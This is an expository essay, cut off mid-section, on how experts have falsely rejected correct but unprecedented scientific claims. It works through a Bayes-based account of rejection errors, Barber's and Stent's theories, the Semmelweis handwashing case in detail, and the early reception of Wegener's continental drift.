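# Expert rejection of correct but unprecedented scientific claims

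## Two ways experts can misjudge a new claim

Experts have repeatedly rejected unprecedented scientific claims that later evidence proved right. A claim is unprecedented if it conflicts with what the experts of its time accept, or lies outside it altogether. Qualified judges are people whose training in the field gives them standing to assess such a claim, such as journal referees, grant committee members and senior professors. They make a false rejection when they turn down a correct claim and a false acceptance when they accept a wrong one.

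AI systems now produce game moves, research ideas and mathematical proofs that specialists cannot easily follow, so qualified judges face unprecedented claims more often. Developers also train many of these systems to produce outputs that judges rate highly, so a judge's errors can carry over into later outputs.

Much scientific judging takes the form of peer review, in which specialists assess a paper or proposal before a journal publishes it or a funder pays for it. The practice is younger than most scientists suppose. According to Physics Today's *In referees we trust?* (2017), the Cambridge scholar William Whewell proposed in 1831 that the Royal Society commission written reports on submitted papers. He hoped the reports would stir up discussion, but the Society soon found them more useful for keeping embarrassing papers out of its journal. *Physical Review* did not begin systematically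 refereeing all papers until the 1960s. Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the publisher PLOS, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2014 that passing peer review means only that one to four people read a paper and saw no major problem in it. Acceptance by a journal is therefore much weaker than acceptance by a field.

Experts are often right to reject an unprecedented claim, even when its author is famous. In 1936 Albert Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen sent *Physical Review* a paper arguing, against the consensus of the time, that gravitational waves do not exist. The editor returned it with a critical referee report and asked for a response. Einstein replied that he had not authorised anyone to show the paper to specialists, called the comments erroneous, and took the paper elsewhere. Detectors registered gravitational waves in 2015, confirming that they exist.

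### The trade-off

Experts cannot look up whether a new claim is correct, so they have to judge it on evidence of uneven quality. Suppose a panel ranks claims by how convincing their evidence looks and accepts those above a certain line. Correct claims will tend to rank higher than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong claims rest on a lucky result or a well-hidden mistake and some correct ones have poor data. Raising the line shuts out more wrong claims but also more correct ones, while lowering it lets in more of both. To make fewer errors of both kinds, the panel needs better evidence, such as a replication by another laboratory, or it needs to make better use of the evidence it has.

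In a hypothetical set of 1,000 unprecedented claims, 20 are correct. The base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be correct, is therefore 2%. Reviewers at first accept 60% of the correct claims and 5% of the wrong ones. They then apply a stricter standard to the same evidence and accept 30% of the correct claims and 1% of the wrong ones.

| | Looser standard | Tighter standard |
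|---|---|---|
| Correct claims accepted | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong claims accepted | 49 | about 10 |
| Correct claims lost | 8 | 14 |
| Share of accepted claims that are correct | about 20% | about 38% |
| Share of rejected claims that are correct | about 0.9% | about 1.4% |

The tighter standard nearly doubles the reliability of accepted claims, but it also rejects six more correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. José Luis Ricón, who collected several dozen cases of underrated discoveries on his blog Nintil, points out that rejection by one journal does limited harm because there are many others, whereas rejection of a grant can mean that nobody does the research. He also accepts that any funder with finite money must tolerate some false rejections.

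The share of correct claims that reviewers reject is easy to confuse with the share of rejections that are wrong. Under the looser standard in the example, the reviewers reject 8 of the 20 correct claims, or 40%. But they reject 939 claims in all, so less than 1% of their rejections are wrong. An outsider who trusts these rejections will therefore seldom be mistaken, even though someone with a correct claim has a 40% chance of being rejected.

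The rule behind the figures is Bayes' theorem, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. In words, the chance that an accepted claim is correct depends on how common correct claims were to begin with, and on how much more readily the reviewers accept a correct claim than a wrong one. Write $b$ for the base rate, $s$ for the share of correct claims that the reviewers accept and $e$ for the share of wrong claims that they accept. Then

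$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,e}$$

With $b = 0.02$, $s = 0.6$ and $e = 0.05$, this gives 0.012/0.061, so about 20% of the accepted claims are correct. If 20% of the submitted claims were correct, equally skilled reviewers would be right about 75% of the claims they accepted. One field can therefore look more gullible than another mostly because of the claims people bring to it.

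### Reasonable and mistaken

A single judge can apply the same rule to a single claim, replacing the base rate with a prior, which is how probable the judge thinks the claim is before looking at its evidence. Suppose the prior is 2%, and the evidence is twelve times likelier to turn up if the claim is correct than if it is wrong. That is respectable evidence, but it raises the probability only to about 20%. Reaching even odds would take evidence 49 times likelier under a correct claim. A judge who rejects the claim at 20% has reasoned well, yet about one in five such claims will be correct.

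Some scientists whose claims were rejected have seen it this way themselves. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* turned down Paul Boyer's manuscript on how cells make the energy-carrying molecule ATP, work that later won him a Nobel Prize. He told a colleague without bitterness that he could see why, since it was a very striking claim.

The weak point of this defence is the prior. Nobody knows the base rate for claims that lie outside accepted knowledge, and the 2% above is made up. An expert who bases the prior on accepted knowledge will set it too low for claims that would correct an error in that knowledge. If the expert sets it at zero, no evidence can raise it.

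### Barber on resistance

The sociologist Bernard Barber of Columbia University opened the modern discussion with "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery", published in *Science* in September 1961. He complained in the subtitle that resistance from scientists themselves had not yet received the scrutiny given to religious and ideological sources of resistance. Barber attributed it partly to scientists' culture, meaning the theories they already hold, their convictions about proper method, and their religious beliefs. He attributed the rest to social arrangements, including the discoverer's professional standing, divisions between specialities, rival schools, and the seniority of older scientists over younger ones.

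Ricón's collection includes cases of both kinds. In 1820 John Herapath submitted to the Royal Society a mathematical account of gases as particles in motion. Humphry Davy, who became the Society's president that year, shared the prejudice of most of his contemporaries against theoretical physics, and Herapath withdrew the paper when he met opposition. Scientists largely ignored his somewhat faulty theory for thirty-five years. In the 1950s Rosalyn Yalow and Solomon Berson found antibodies to insulin in people treated with it. Immunologists at the time believed that the immune system could not recognise such a small molecule, and two journals rejected the paper before one of them accepted it with a discreetly changed title.

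In *obstructions to new ideas*, a set of slides that starts from Barber's paper, the mathematician Steve Smale hypothesized that a scientist's picture of the field matures early, at about thirty, much as a native language does, and that later ideas fall outside it almost by definition. This is a conjecture by analogy, and testing it would require data on who resisted which ideas and at what age.

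Barber's list includes influences that affect the two errors very differently. If a judge marks a claim down because its author is unknown or works in another department, and those facts are weak evidence of whether the claim is true, the judge rejects more correct claims and catches hardly any more wrong ones. But most claims that contradict a well-tested theory are wrong, so a judge who was more open to them would accept more wrong claims as well as more correct ones.

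### Stent on premature discoveries

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent addressed this harder kind of resistance in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (*Scientific American*, December 1972). He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to canonical, or generally accepted, knowledge. He wanted a test that did more than restate that nobody had taken notice.

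Stent's main case was Oswald Avery's 1944 demonstration that genes consist of DNA. An extract from a virulent strain of pneumonia bacteria could turn a harmless strain virulent, and Avery purified the active substance and identified it as DNA. Geneticists knew of the result and discussed it, but by Stent's account they could do little with it. When twenty eminent geneticists wrote essays for their field's fiftieth anniversary in 1950, only one gave Avery more than a passing mention, and that one, a colleague of his, doubted that the material was pure DNA. Stent attributed the neglect to the way chemists had long pictured DNA. They thought it was the same four units repeating in regular order, and such a molecule could not carry hereditary information.

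Erwin Chargaff had disproved that picture by 1950, when he showed that the proportions of the four units vary from one organism to another. Two years later, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase reported that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA goes in and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Opinion shifted within months, although up to a fifth of the protein could still have entered the cell. The result persuaded people partly because Chargaff had already raised the prior by making the conclusion thinkable.

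Not everyone accepted Stent's reading. A microbiologist had already written to him recalling the excitement that greeted Avery's paper. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg drafted a rebuttal, *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery, MacLeod and McCarty*, which *Scientific American* did not publish. Stent also counted Gregor Mendel's work on heredity as premature. *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity* (Müller-Wille, 2018) recounts how historians have disputed that as well.

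Stent's purer example of false rejection is the chemist Michael Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, published between 1914 and 1916. Polanyi assumed that the force on a gas molecule depends only on its position, not on other molecules nearby. He had strong experimental support, but physicists had just discovered the role of electrical forces in matter, and an electrical attraction would not behave that way. The authorities found the theory ridiculous, and Polanyi believed he would have lost his career if he had not also published more acceptable work. In the 1930s a new account of molecular forces drawing on quantum mechanics made his results conceivable, and chemists rediscovered the theory in the 1950s.

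Half a century later, Polanyi thought that this miscarriage could not have been avoided. He wrote that scientists must presume that evidence against their shared view of nature is invalid and set it aside even when they cannot explain it, in the hope that it will prove false or irrelevant. He had good reason to say the opposite, which gives his view some weight. But it is still one man's judgement, and it leaves open how long scientists should go on setting such evidence aside.

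Stent also applied his criterion to claims of his own time. In the 1960s, some psychologists claimed that an untrained animal could acquire a learned memory by being injected with or fed tissue from a trained one. Few neurophysiologists tried to check the claim, and Stent thought they were justified because nothing known about the brain suggested a mechanism by which a molecule could store such a memory. In the best-known version, James McConnell reported the effect in untrained flatworms that ate pieces of trained ones. Many laboratories later failed to reproduce even the training. Stent judged extrasensory perception the same way. Following the philosopher C. West Churchman, he reasoned that without a hypothesis of how it could work, nobody can say which observations only extrasensory perception would explain.

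Under Stent's criterion, both Avery's claim, which was right, and memory transfer, which was probably a mistake, were premature. A premature claim is one the field cannot yet use, and it may be true or false. Stent nonetheless held that scientists are right to ignore such claims, and a later collection of essays, *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, examined that position at length. In *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and Lederberg instead described premature discoveries as those that scientists neglected at the time and that people later called ahead of their time. By that definition, no one could call memory transfer premature unless it later succeeded.

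### Why famous cases mislead

Ricón acknowledges that we know about the cases on his list because they eventually succeeded, which seriously limits what such lists can prove. In the worked example, a historian looking back at the looser standard would find the 8 correct claims that reviewers rejected. Hardly anyone writes about the other 931 rejected claims, which were wrong. If the historian counts only the 8, every rejection looks like a mistake. The historian's list would also omit the 12 correct claims that reviewers accepted, so it could not show what share of correct claims reviewers reject.

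Anthologies have the same bias. In the Was Darwin Wrong review of *Rebels, Mavericks, and Heretics in Biology*, the reviewer found four Nobel laureates among the book's subjects and observed that scientists apparently had to start as rebels and end in the mainstream to be included. Many rebels never join the mainstream. For *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, researchers contacted dozens of well-qualified scientists who dispute established physics, though their qualifications don't establish whether any of them is right. Some of these scientists fund their own work and present it at conferences for alternative views.

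In many well-known rejections of claims that were later vindicated, experts did not mistake a true claim for a false one. Editors at two economics journals turned down George Akerlof's paper on markets with poorly informed buyers because they thought the subject trivial, and *Physical Review Letters* dismissed Theodore Maiman's report of the first working laser as uninteresting. These editors misjudged the importance of the work, not its truth. Akerlof's third rejection came closer to mistaking a true claim for a false one, because the referees argued that he was wrong and added that economics would be different if he were right. Lynn Margulis said that about fifteen journals rejected her paper on the origin of complex cells "because it was flawed", and also because it was too new for anyone to evaluate. Peyton Rous, who found a virus that causes tumours in chickens, later argued that cancer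 in general was viral, and his critics were right to reject that broader claim.

To measure how often reviewers reject novel work that proves good, researchers need a sample of claims collected before anyone knew how they would turn out, including those that later failed.

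## Semmelweis and handwashing, 1847 to 1865

Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor at the Vienna General Hospital, is the most famous victim of a false rejection. In 1847 he concluded that doctors' hands were carrying childbed fever, an often fatal infection of women who have just given birth, from the dissecting room to the maternity ward. He made the doctors wash in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply. Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen had already suspected birth attendants of spreading the fever in 1795, as had Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston in 1843. The disease did not disappear after Semmelweis's discovery, and Austrian obstetricians were still arguing about its cause thirty years later. Yet many people believe, as Loudon (2005) summarized in *Semmelweis and his thesis*, that he was the first to discover that the fever was contagious, that his discovery all but ended it, and that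 his colleagues' opposition drove him to madness and an early death.

### Two clinics and their death rates

The hospital treated poor women free of charge, and in return they let students practise on them. From about 1840, doctors and medical students staffed its first maternity clinic, while midwives and their pupils staffed the second. The first clinic admitted patients four days a week and the second three, so a woman's clinic depended on the day she arrived. The table shows the share of women who died in each clinic, according to Semmelweis's own figures. Washing began in the first clinic in mid-May 1847.

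| Year | First clinic (doctors) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 1842 | 15.8% | 7.6% |
| 1843 | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 1844 | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| 1845 | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| 1847 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1849 | 2.7% | 2.6% |

In the six full years before handwashing began, 1,989 of the 20,042 women in the first clinic died (9.9%), compared with 691 of 17,791 in the second (3.9%). The true gap was probably wider. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) rechecked Semmelweis's data in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* and describe how, in the worst months, the first clinic sent its sick women to other wards, where their deaths were recorded under the general hospital.

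Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, call the admission rule almost a randomised trial. It was not fully random because women knew the first clinic's reputation and tried to arrive on days when it wasn't admitting patients. Stang and colleagues suspect that healthier women succeeded more often, which would have left the first clinic with less healthy patients. Semmelweis did not record women's health on admission, so nobody can correct for this possible difference.

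### Looking for the cause

Many doctors attributed the fever to "atmospheric-cosmic-telluric" conditions, meaning influences from the air, the heavens and the earth. Semmelweis reasoned that these would affect both clinics alike and so could not explain why one lost more than twice as many women. He dismissed crowding because the second clinic was more crowded. Some people thought the priest frightened patients when he walked through the first clinic to a dying woman, ringing a bell. Semmelweis had him come silently by another route, but the deaths continued. Semmelweis also had women give birth on their sides, as they did in the second clinic, but this made no difference.

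The building was an unlikely cause of the deaths. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) translates an 1849 report by Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician who had visited Semmelweis. Wieger recorded that the authorities had once made the two clinics exchange wards, and that the deaths had moved with the first clinic.

Later analysis has undermined Semmelweis's reason for ruling out overcrowding. He sorted his monthly figures by number of patients and found no sign that fuller months were deadlier. But many of those months came from the period when the first clinic was sending its sick patients away, which made its death counts unreliable. When Stang and colleagues used only the months with reliable counts, deaths rose with the number of patients in both clinics.

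Semmelweis also had to explain other patterns. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital fell ill less often than those who gave birth inside it, as did women who gave birth prematurely. A long first stage of labour almost always led to the fever in the first clinic but was harmless in the second.

In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine and a colleague of Semmelweis, died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. The damage in his body looked like the damage in the women's bodies, and Semmelweis inferred that matter from corpses had killed them all. Doctors and students went from dissections to examining women in labour, whereas student midwives did not attend autopsies. Women who had given birth in the street no longer needed examining, while a woman whose labour lasted three days might be examined thirty times. This also fitted the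 hospital's history. The death rate was about 0.8% in a typical year between 1784 and 1822, and reached 7.5% in 1823, when routine dissection began.

Soap did not remove the smell of corpses from the hands, so Semmelweis chose a chlorine solution that did.

### What the figures supported

From June 1847 to February 1849, 122 of the 6,189 women in the first clinic died, or 2.0%. In 1848 the two clinics had the same death rate for the first time since the staff had separated. Stang and colleagues checked whether hidden transfers could explain the full drop in the first clinic's death rate from 1846 to 1848. They considered it unrealistic, because the clinic would have had to send away another 360 women who then died, in addition to the 45 deaths it recorded in 1848.

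The death rate had already dropped before handwashing began. It averaged 4.9% from November 1846 to March 1847 and was 1.9% in February. Semmelweis attributed the low rate to fewer autopsies, because Breit, the assistant in charge during those months, seldom went to them, and neither did his students. Semmelweis, a keen dissector, took over again on 20 March, and in April 57 of 312 women died, or 18.3%. Stang and colleagues liken this to stopping a suspect drug and then giving it again. Semmelweis's explanation fits the dates, but he gave it afterwards, and a sceptic looking only at the numbers would have seen the death rate fall and rise without any handwashing.

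The second clinic's death rate also changed on its own, falling from 7.6% in 1842 to 2.0% in 1845. By 1848 it was 2.6 points below its earlier average, while the first clinic's was 8.6 points below. If the first clinic's rate would have fallen as much as the second's without handwashing, handwashing could explain the remaining six points or so. That is still a large effect, equal to some 200 lives a year in a clinic of that size.

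### What colleagues objected to

Semmelweis published nothing at first. His friend Ferdinand von Hebra announced the discovery in a Vienna medical journal in December 1847, but presented the evidence badly. According to Kadar and Croft, Hebra compared a death rate of 18% before handwashing with 2.45% after it. He based the 18% only on April and May 1847, the two worst months of that year, and left out January to March, when the rate was much lower.

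Professor Levy in Copenhagen answered that Semmelweis's observations were too volatile and his experience too uncertain to support a scientific result. Both he and Johann Klein, who ran the first clinic and was Semmelweis's superior, thought the drop in deaths might be statistical fluctuation. After Wieger published the clinic's yearly figures, the *Gazette médicale de Paris* commented in 1850 that the fall "could be due to a completely different circumstance", since epidemics of childbed fever were known to be unpredictable. Even a sympathetic visitor, Heinrich Schwartz, wrote to his chief that one dared declare only that the deaths had fallen after the washing, not because of it. Kadar and Croft argue that this doubt about the cause was the main objection in Europe.

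The objection was fair against a single column of numbers, which is roughly what the Paris editor had, since the yearly rates Wieger published were for the first clinic. It is much weaker when the two clinics are compared. But few doctors were used to reasoning from such comparisons, and nobody yet had a statistical test for telling a real difference from chance.

Levy also objected that the trace of matter under a doctor's fingernails was too small to kill. The objection made sense if the matter was a poison, because a poison's effect depends on its dose. A trace can kill because bacteria multiply, but in 1848 doctors who knew of microorganisms thought they were a product of disease, not its cause. Semmelweis believed that decaying matter entered the blood through the wounds of childbirth and broke the blood down, but he could not explain why so little was enough.

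Levy's own hospital gave him another reason to doubt that corpses were the only source of the fever. Sinclair's *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (1909) quotes Levy as saying that his staff rarely performed autopsies and never willingly examined women in labour on the same day. Yet by Semmelweis's account, the Copenhagen hospital suffered so badly from the fever that its survival was in question.

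Other physicians explained the fever differently. Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis as assistant in Vienna, listed thirty causes, including chilling, poor diet and bad ventilation. Ede Flórián Birly attributed it to bowel infections, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*. The American obstetrician Charles Meigs, attacking the idea of contagion in general, asked why a contagion should strike women around childbirth and spare everyone else. Kolletschka's death provided the answer, because he and these women all had wounds. Rudolf Virchow in Berlin, the leading pathologist in the German-speaking world, also opposed Semmelweis's doctrine, and his authority made it harder for others to accept.

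Semmelweis turned to animal experiments to try to meet the demand for proof of cause. In 1849 he and a colleague introduced infected matter into nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven of them showed damage like that in women with childbed fever. His colleague's personal troubles cut the work short. The physiologist Ernst Brücke repeated the experiments the following year with ambiguous results, and advised that only more clinical trials could settle the matter. Wieger, who was already convinced that Semmelweis was right, had failed to infect any rabbits.

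Joseph Skoda, one of the faculty's leading physicians, proposed a commission to examine Semmelweis's results and compare them with the street births. The faculty agreed but left Klein off it. Klein protested, the ministry intervened, and the commission never began work. Klein then let Semmelweis's appointment lapse in March 1849, and Semmelweis could no longer run clinical trials. This was the social resistance that Barber described. It cannot be defended as caution about evidence, because it prevented the inquiry that the cautious critics needed.

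### One cause for every case

Semmelweis asked his colleagues to accept both handwashing and his claim that decaying matter was the only cause of childbed fever. *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory* (Carter, 1985) quotes him as writing, "in every case, without a single exception, I assume only one cause". He explained that English physicians believed decaying matter could cause the fever but allowed other causes as well.

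Many readers missed this difference and took him for another contagionist, someone who held that the fever passed from one patient to the next. In January 1852 an American notice of his work, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, presented it as overwhelming proof that the fever spread this way. Győry's essay on the confusion, *Semmelweis Ignác (1818–1865) tanításának összetévesztése az angol contagionisták egyoldalú nézetével*, contrasts the English doctors' one-sided theory, which dealt only with living patients, with Semmelweis's view that childbed fever was simply pyaemia, a blood poisoning that anyone with a wound could catch. In continental Europe, where most doctors blamed bad air, people who mistook his theory for contagionism dismissed it because they had already rejected contagionism.

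Semmelweis identified more sources of childbed fever as he met new cases. At first he had staff disinfect their hands only on entering the ward. In October 1847 doctors began their rounds with a woman who had a festering cancer of the womb, and eleven of the twelve women they examined after her caught the fever. He then required washing between patients. A month later a patient with an infected knee seemed to have contaminated the air of her room, and he concluded that such patients needed isolation. He later added that tissue left in the womb could decay and infect the mother without any outside contamination.

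Philosophers of science disagree sharply about how well Semmelweis reasoned. They have used the episode for decades to illustrate good scientific method (Scholl 2012, *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*). The surgeon and biographer Sherwin Nuland considered his work a perfect example of scientific logic (*The Enigma of Semmelweis*, 1980). Tulodziecki (2013, *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*) replied that he reasoned less well than people think, and that recognizing this explains the long rejection of his views. She argued that colleagues doubted his final theory partly because he had twice before wrongly insisted that he had found the only cause.

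Kadar and Croft deny that this happened, noting that Semmelweis never published an earlier theory that named corpses alone and that he described self-infection in his first public lecture, in May 1850. They seem right about the order of events. But their own evidence supports Tulodziecki's broader point, since the objection they uncovered was a sound criticism of inferring that one event caused another because it came first. The claim to have found the only cause was also hard to test. A case with no corpse and no infected neighbour could always be attributed to self-infection, so a critic could reasonably ask what observation would count against the theory.

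Semmelweis was right that childbed fever was a blood infection, that it entered through wounds and that hands usually carried it, but he wrongly thought decaying matter caused it. Bacteria cause the disease, most often streptococci, and a person who has touched nothing decayed can pass them to a patient.

### Silence, then the open letters

Several historians have blamed the rejection on poor communication, but Kadar and Croft show that this cannot be the whole explanation. In the usual account, Skoda's lecture to the Academy of Sciences in October 1849 mentioned only corpses as a source of infection, and Semmelweis did not correct the error for more than a decade. *Ignaz Semmelweis: a victim of harassment?* similarly faults Semmelweis's friends for leaving out infection from the living. Yet six months before the lecture, Wieger had described a midwife who infected many women with a single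 dirty sponge, and the Paris editorial rejected the argument anyway.

Semmelweis returned to Hungary in October 1850 and later became a professor in Pest. He did not publish his book until 1861. In the preface, he wrote that he disliked polemics and had expected the truth to prevail with time. The book was long and repetitive, and its final part dealt with his critics. One opponent mocked his doctrine as the Koran of puerperal theology. After the book, he wrote open letters to leading professors. In one that Sinclair quotes, he told a colleague that "a good deal of homicide" was still possible in a new hospital with the most modern equipment.

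These letters are unlikely to have won him support, but he wrote them more than ten years after Levy, Klein and the Paris editor had made up their minds. *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* goes further and calls the idea that his character was to blame a myth of the past forty years. His long delay in publishing probably did more damage than his angry letters, because the complete figures for both clinics did not appear in print until 1861. He died in an asylum in August 1865, aged 47, of injuries he suffered when attendants beat him.

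### Washing without the theory

Some doctors accepted both chlorine washing and Semmelweis's explanation for it. Gustav Michaelis, who directed the maternity hospital in Kiel, introduced the washing there and supported Semmelweis. Lynøe and colleagues report that many clinicians who rejected his reasoning still adopted chlorine washing, and that some in Britain already used it because they believed in contagion. Nobody seems to have counted the hospitals that used it, so it is hard to tell how far the practice spread.

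A doctor who blamed bad air or contagion could sensibly wash without changing that belief, because the figures showed that something about the washing worked. Theory still affected how well people washed. Vienna officially kept the rule under Braun, yet 9.1% of the women in the first clinic died in 1854. Semmelweis suspected that Braun's contempt for the doctrine had made the students careless. He may have been right, but 6.2% of the women in the midwives' clinic died that year too, so the students' carelessness cannot explain all the deaths.

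### Lister, Pasteur and the obstetricians

Obstetricians did not take up disinfection until the 1870s, when they learned it from surgery. The British surgeon Joseph Lister had introduced antiseptic wound treatment in 1867, inspired by Louis Pasteur's work on microorganisms. *Antiseptics leave the Clinic* (Hilber, 2021) found that Austrian maternity clinics took their hygiene rules from Lister and did not rediscover Semmelweis. An exhibition described in *Searching for Semmelweis* credited Lister with saying that surgery owed most to Semmelweis, the great son of Hungary. Lister never said this, and he denied that Semmelweis's work had influenced him.

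Lister persuaded people with less evidence than Semmelweis had. By Lynøe and colleagues' count, Lister's results of 1870 came from a before-and-after comparison of 75 patients, whereas Semmelweis had thousands of women and a second clinic to compare against. But Lister could point to Pasteur's germs as the cause, and his spray disinfected the air over the wound, which suited doctors who believed that bad air caused disease. The spray also put less blame on the surgeon's hands.

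An early link between Semmelweis and germs came from the clinic of his rival Braun. Carl Mayrhofer became Braun's assistant in 1862, looked for airborne organisms on his advice, and identified microbes that he considered necessary for every case of childbed fever. According to an article in the Hungarian journal *Orvostörténeti közlemények* (1982), nobody else writing on the disease in the ten years after Semmelweis's book named a necessary cause. In the late 1870s Pasteur grew streptococci from the blood of a woman with the fever.

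Acceptance was gradual even then. In 1877 the Prague obstetrician Ludwig Kleinwächter published a textbook that described the fever as a blood disease caused by decaying organic matter, often carried on the hands of doctors and midwives. This was close to Semmelweis's theory, but Kleinwächter did not name him and still regarded the role of bacteria as unconfirmed. Austria made antisepsis compulsory for midwives in 1881. By 1909, Sinclair wrote, the death rate in the Vienna hospital was a twentieth of the 1848 rate that had pleased Semmelweis.

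### The "Semmelweis reflex"

The term "Semmelweis reflex" now means an automatic tendency to reject new evidence because it contradicts established beliefs. An essay in The New York Review of Books drew a similar lesson from Semmelweis's story, that eminence and authority could breed "crass stupidity and bitter jealousy".

Semmelweis's critics mostly gave reasons, some of them good, so much of the rejection was reasonable but mistaken. Several of the most eminent men in Vienna, including Hebra, Skoda and the pathologist Carl von Rokitansky, supported him. Lynøe and colleagues think that many doctors also recoiled from the implication that they had killed thousands of women. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because few people would have put such a motive in writing.

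Established beliefs did contribute to Semmelweis's failure to persuade other doctors. Gillies (2005), in *Hempelian and Kuhnian approaches in the philosophy of medicine*, adapted Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, the framework of assumptions that a scientific community shares, and argued that it explains the failure better than some of the usual external reasons do. Doctors who classified diseases by bad air or contagion could not account for an illness that came equally from a corpse, a cancer and an infected knee. Judging evidence by such a framework is slower and more deliberate than a reflex, and Polanyi defended this habit.

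The critics' position is hardest to defend on the practice of chlorine washing, because they could have tested it themselves. Chlorine was cheap, and Hebra had asked the directors of maternity hospitals to report results that confirmed or contradicted the discovery. A director who suspected that the Vienna figures were due to chance could have tried washing for a year. Levy dismissed the claim although, by his own account, the staff at his hospital hardly ever used chlorine. When Semmelweis answered him ten years later, he asked what Levy believed now and why Copenhagen had needed to build a new maternity hospital.

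## Continental drift, 1912 to 1967

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. Geologists had no quick way to test the idea, and most rejected it in the 1920s, Americans most harshly. Opinion turned within a few years of 1966, when drift became part of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's rigid outer shell consists of separate moving plates. The plates carry the continents along at a few centimetres a year.

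In *Continental Drift*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes rejects the usual textbook explanation that geologists dismissed Wegener's theory because he could not say what moved the continents.

### Wegener's case

Before Wegener, others had suggested that continents move. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces the idea to the geographer Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and flood had torn America away from Europe and Africa. In 1858 Antonio Snider-Pellegrini published maps of the continents before and after they separated. Wegener noticed the matching Atlantic coastlines in 1910 and built a much fuller case than his predecessors.

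Wegener proposed continental drift while the prevailing theory of mountain-building was failing. Most nineteenth-century geologists believed that the Earth was cooling and shrinking, and that mountains were wrinkles in its surface, like those on a drying apple. But geologists mapping the Alps and the Appalachians found that folding had shortened the rock layers by hundreds of miles, far more than shrinkage could explain. Physicists also found that radioactive elements in rocks give off heat, which undercut the assumption of steady cooling. In 1921 the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". Oreskes (2011) quotes this remark in *Plate tectonics* to show that geology was ready for a new theory.

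Wegener's simplest evidence was the fit between South America and Africa. Coastlines are a poor guide because a small change in sea level shifts them, so he proposed matching the continents at their true edges, where the sea floor drops steeply to the deep ocean. He did not pursue the idea in detail. Samuel Carey showed in 1958 that the continents fit much more closely at these edges, and Edward Bullard and his colleagues confirmed it in *The Fit of the Continents around the Atlantic* (1965).

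Fossils and rocks also matched across the oceans. According to O'Hara's *Continental Drift* (2018), geologists had known since the 1870s that Africa, India and Australia shared ancient plants and reptiles. Wegener compared his method to reassembling a torn newspaper. Two edges may fit by coincidence, but if the lines of print also run across the tear, the pieces belong together.

Wegener also used evidence of ancient climates. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets covered parts of South Africa, South America, India and Australia, some of which are now in the tropics. A single ice cap explains all the traces of ice if those lands once lay together near the South Pole. If they had always been where they are today, ice must have covered lowlands near the equator.

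Wegener's worst mistake was to claim that people could already measure the movement of continents. Danish expeditions had determined Greenland's longitude by astronomical timekeeping, and in the 1929 edition of his book he put its westward drift at about 36 metres a year. The true rate is a few centimetres, roughly a thousand times less. At Greenland's latitude, a timing error of one second shifts the calculated position by about 120 metres, while a century of real drift is only a few metres, so the drift he reported was mostly measurement error. A geologist who checked the book's boldest figure had good reason to distrust the rest.

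Wegener suggested that two main forces moved the continents. The Earth's spin pushes floating land very slightly towards the equator, an effect he called the flight from the poles, and the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon might drag land westward. Both forces exist, but they are far too weak to move continents.

### Floating continents and land bridges

Much of the argument turned on isostasy, the principle that the Earth's crust floats on denser material below, as wood floats on water. A thick block of wood rides higher than a thin one and also reaches deeper. In the same way, a mountain range can stand on a deep root of light rock that holds it up. If the crust has density $\rho_c$ and the material beneath has density $\rho_m$, a range of height $h$ needs a root of depth

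$$r = h\,\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_m - \rho_c}$$

With typical densities of 2.8 and 3.3 tonnes per cubic metre, the root is 5.6 times as deep as the range is high, so mountains 5 km high need a root about 28 km deep.

Geologists who thought continents stayed in place had explained the matching fossils by land bridges that animals and plants once crossed, such as Archhelenis, which supposedly joined Africa to Brazil. Isostasy made it hard to believe that these bridges had sunk, because light continental rock cannot sink into denser rock. Wegener concluded that if the continents had once been connected, and the connection could not have sunk, the continents must have moved sideways.

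Isostasy also counted against the idea that the Earth's interior was too stiff for anything to move through it. Scandinavia is still rising because the ice that weighed it down has melted, so the material underneath must be able to flow. But this showed only vertical movement with a known cause, and Wegener's theory required horizontal movement over thousands of kilometres.

In 1932 two leading American geologists, Charles Schuchert of Yale and Bailey Willis of Stanford, defended the land bridge theory by proposing narrower bridges, like the isthmus of Panama, that had risen from time to time and later subsided. Oreskes calls this ad hoc, since the only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain. Many geologists accepted it anyway. It removed most of the force of the fossil evidence for drift, because the fossils gave no reason to favor drift to anyone who thought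 both theories predicted them equally well. It did much less to explain the glacial evidence or the fit of the continents' edges.

### Jeffreys and the forces

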